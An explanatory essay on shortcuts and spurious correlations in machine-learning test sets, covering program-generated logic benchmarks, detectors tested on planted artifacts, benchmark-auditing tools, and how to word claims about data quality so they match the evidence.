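Suppose 75 per cent of pizza reviews are favourable and 75 per cent of sushi reviews are unfavourable. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review favourable. This correlation is an artifact in the ordinary sense, and it would mislead a model wherever people prefer sushi.

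The opposite case involves negation.

| | "was" | "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| "disappointing" | Unfavourable | Favourable |

If "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, no single word predicts the label, yet changing any one word reverses it. People don't use these phrases equally often in real reviews. Suppose that of ten satisfied customers, nine write "was great" and one writes "wasn't disappointing", while of ten dissatisfied customers, nine write "was disappointing" and one writes "wasn't great". Then 90 per cent of the reviews containing "great" are favourable. By Gardner and colleagues' definition, "great" is an artifact, even though the customers were writing naturally. To remove the correlation, somebody would have to collect as many reviews that say "wasn't great" as reviews that say "was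 great".

Asking whether changing the feature would change the correct label avoids this result, but someone has to know the answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, describes such a test as one that alters a property an analyst believes to be irrelevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label depends on some of the features researchers call spurious, so a model should not ignore them. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject.

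The general argument runs as follows.

1. If the labels are correct and the task has definite answers, each input determines its label. Some function f of the input therefore gives the right label every time.
2. The value of f is itself a feature of the input, usually a complicated one, and it predicts the label perfectly.
3. If every predictive feature were a shortcut, f would be one too. Only a test whose labels had nothing to do with its inputs would be free of shortcuts.
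4. So some predictive features have to count as legitimate. The test set cannot determine which, because a shortcut that works on every example gives exactly the same answers as f.

In the pictures of stars and moons, shape and location both predicted the label perfectly. Location was a shortcut because the researchers wanted a model that recognised shapes. If they had wanted a program that reported where an object is, shape would have been the shortcut. Gardner and colleagues make a similar point about the word "amazing". They consider it a useful cue for a system that only has to sort real film reviews accurately, but a misleading one in a test of whether a machine understands language.

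Many of these judgements are easy. The grey square, for example, is clearly not part of a cat. But the claim that a test set is free of every shortcut has no definite meaning until someone states the task and the conditions under which a model's rule must still work.

### Tests written by a program

The best reply to this pessimism concerns tests that a program generates from start to finish. Imagine a program that picks "cat" or "dog" at random, draws the animal, and then chooses the background, lighting and position with random numbers that do not depend on the animal. Write N for all of these incidental choices together. Then

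P(Y = y | g(N)) = P(Y = y), for every label y and every function g.

No combination of the incidental features, however complicated, predicts the label. A single argument covers every combination, so nobody needs to list them. The labels are also correct unless the program has a bug. Inspecting photographs from the web could not establish as much.

But the formula describes the program, and a finite sample from the program will contain some chance correlations between features and labels. If a test has 1,000 pictures and 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the label, the best-matching feature will typically agree with the label on about 55 per cent of the pictures by luck. More pictures reduce this problem. A harder problem is that the formula covers only the incidental features, and the part of the input that determines the label can also contain easy cues.

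In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found shortcuts in a logic test. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the label records whether the query follows. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules, and a program computes every label. One version of the program first chooses the facts and rules at random. Adding a rule can make more queries provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true", which was the more common answer above 40 rules. A model could therefore do better than guessing by counting rules.

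The researchers adjusted the sampling so that, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules was almost useless for predicting the answer. But this was only the simplest of many such statistics. They argue that there may be countless others and that removing them all together is computationally infeasible. These cues are also hard to classify, because the correlation with the number of rules follows from logic rather than from carelessness in building the data, yet counting rules does not prove anything.

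To see what a model learns from such problems, they split 560,000 of them into training, validation and test sets and trained BERT. They also wrote a second program that first decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules to fit. Both programs can produce every possible problem, and both use the same rules of logic. The table gives percentage accuracy on problems that need zero, three and six reasoning steps.

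| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, slightly altered | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

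BERT scored almost perfectly when the test problems came from the same program as its training data, and much worse on longer problems from another program. BERT is large enough to do better, since Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand weights with which it solves every problem of up to ten steps. Current language models are much stronger than BERT and might also do better, but the cues are in the problems whichever model is tested. The results show that BERT's method depended on how the problems were sampled, but not which cues it used.

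Knowing the program did let the researchers rule out label errors and stray marks. It also let them produce a second test with the same logic but different statistics, which nobody can do as exactly with photographs.

### What an empty search shows

With ordinary data, researchers have to search for problems and decide what to conclude when they find none. For label errors, they can calculate an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong and someone checks 300 examples chosen at random. If the checker recognises every error, the probability of finding none is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when e is about 1 per cent. Finding no errors therefore gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the checker notices only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 2 per cent.

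This works because the test set is a list of examples, each with the same chance of being checked. There is no complete list of possible shortcuts, so testing 300 features and finding nothing is evidence only about those 300. SNLI's 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs, and those pairs leave out word order, meaning and sentence length. Testing all the pairs would also raise the required z from about 5 to about 6.6, so it could miss a weak cue that a narrower search would have caught.

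Finding no shortcut is still evidence that a test set has none if the search would probably have found one. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of photograph collections contain a visible mark that goes with one class. If a method that detects nine out of ten such marks and never raises a false alarm finds none in a collection, the chance that the collection has one drops from 40 to about 6 per cent. If the method detects only two in ten, the chance drops to about 35 per cent. Researchers can estimate how often a method succeeds by planting artifacts and counting how many it finds.

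### Detectors tested on planted artifacts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then added the artifact to test images that a model had placed in other classes and counted how often the model switched to the artifact's class. They treated models that switched more than 85 per cent of the time as relying on the artifact, and used models that switched less than 10 per cent of the time as a comparison.

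The researchers tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged dog photographs resembled an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. Identical images score 1, and the researchers treat anything above 0.75 as high.

| Heatmap method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
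| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost equally whether or not the model used it, and the simplest method highlighted it slightly more for the model that didn't. The differences between the models were mostly larger on the X-rays. No heatmap method worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

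The second kind of explanation measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user supplies. It exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those as concepts, but when they supplied only ordinary medical concepts, the results for the two kinds of model did not differ significantly. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer, and it also required the user to choose the right image to ask about.

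Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only some of the participants about possible artifacts. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on an artifact, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
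| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations raised some doubt even among people who had not been warned, whose median rating fell from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training images also gave 3 to the classifier that was not faulty. Only those who had both a warning and the concept scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of scoring explanations and argues, more hopefully, that some of them may reveal artifacts the user does not know about.

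In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) planted two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", in sentences from film reviews. Where both appeared, their order determined the label, and either one alone had no bearing on it. A BERT model trained on this data scored 100 per cent on a test made up entirely of sentences containing both words, while a model trained on the original data did no better than chance on the same test, so the first model had certainly learned the shortcut. The researchers then used four methods to rank words by their importance to the model's answer, and measured what share of the top-ranked words were the planted ones.

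| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.31 |

In the experiments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a single planted word was easy to find, but not every method reliably found a pair, and a method that worked for one model could fail on another. Even a perfect score means only that both words ranked at the top. A reader of the ranking would still have to work out that their order mattered. The paper acknowledges that developers usually do not know the shortcut in advance.

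Delzer and Bender point out another weakness of inspecting explanations one at a time. A heatmap can look sensible only because that picture lacks the cue. The program SpRAy addresses this by grouping the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity. On a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red, it separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those recognised by shape. But Delzer and Bender found that it worked less well when features were complex or very few examples broke the pattern.

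### Checking benchmarks, and checking the checks

Each method covers one kind of flaw, so it makes sense to report flaws separately. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built *BenchMarker*, a toolkit that gives multiple-choice tests three scores. It uses language models to check whether a question appears online, whether its options give the answer away, and whether it breaks any of 19 rules educators use for writing exam questions.

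BenchMarker's shortcut score directly addresses which ways of answering count as legitimate. Three language models try to answer from the options alone and then guess what the question was. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that question. BenchMarker flags an item only if the models answer correctly but guess the question wrong. Someone testing reading comprehension might flag both routes, so the score depends on a judgement about the task, though BenchMarker makes that judgement explicit.

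The researchers compared the toolkit's labels with people's. With GPT-5 as the judge, the toolkit's labels for shortcuts matched people's on 82 per cent of items, while always answering "no flaw" would have matched on 64 per cent. For writing errors, the figures were 81 and 74 per cent. When the toolkit flagged a question as appearing online, it was right 86 per cent of the time, but the published scores imply that it found only about 56 per cent of the questions that people had found there. Its estimate that 47 per cent of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, appears online is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

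The separate scores also show when a repair introduces new flaws. MMLU-Pro made an older test harder by having a language model write additional wrong options. Accuracy fell, as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and some were actually correct. A single measure of difficulty would have counted the whole change as an improvement.

An audit can also fail without anybody noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (July 2026) described failures in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They edited the questions, some in ways that should have changed the answers and some in ways that should not, and checked whether two language models' scores changed.

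For two of the benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the models. The program recorded a new format for the answer labels, but the code that wrote the final prompts ignored that record, so all of those prompts were identical to the originals. The results would have suggested that the change had no effect on the models. In another case, the program could extract an answer from only 44 per cent of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong. While repairing the first fault, the researchers introduced another. The scoring program looked for the answers only among the most probable next words, and when they were missing, the measured effect of edits that should not have changed the answers became exactly zero.

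The same thing could happen in the corner-mark task. If a bug stopped the squares from being pasted, the artifact gap would be zero for every model. Comparing the image files would catch that, and so would running the test on a model known to follow the square.

Li, Fan and Zhuang propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone treats its result as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were not yet in use. Their study shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

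### Wording a claim to match the evidence

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, September 2026) offers a good example of wording. Its dataset tests whether models decline to answer when a picture does not contain the answer. In some earlier tests of this kind, the question or the picture alone revealed which items were unanswerable. In one set of 400 questions about tables, the developers had blanked out cells, and a small classifier given only the pictures could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with 99.7 per cent accuracy.

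He and Chen filtered their own questions to remove such cues, then ran the same kind of classifier on the 300 test items, half of which were answerable. It scored 48.2 per cent from the questions and 47.6 per cent from the pictures. They interpret this as "weak label predictability under the evaluated unimodal probes", where "unimodal" means that each classifier received either the question or the picture, but not both.

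That wording is accurate but limited. The classifiers could not have found a cue that requires both the question and the picture. The question-only classifier used the same underlying network as the filter, so a different network might find patterns that both missed. With 300 items, the standard error is about 2.9 points, enough to hide a small advantage over guessing. The success on the blanked tables does show that the method can find a strong cue in a few hundred items. Elsewhere, He and Chen write that their procedure eliminates superficial shortcuts, which is more than these results support.

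A person checked the labels of 100 test items and found 93 correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline. So roughly 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, which no one could have learned from the near-chance scores.

Overbroad claims can be rewritten in the same way. Take "The test set is clean, so the model does not use shortcuts." For an imaginary version of the corner-mark task, a supportable replacement would be:

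According to the researchers' record of where they pasted grey squares, the 1,000 test photographs contain none. A network that saw only the bottom right corner of each photograph scored 51 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Two people checked the labels of 300 randomly chosen photographs and found no errors. Adding a square to every photograph lowered the model's accuracy by 2 points. Nobody tested for cues elsewhere in the photographs or for combinations of cues.
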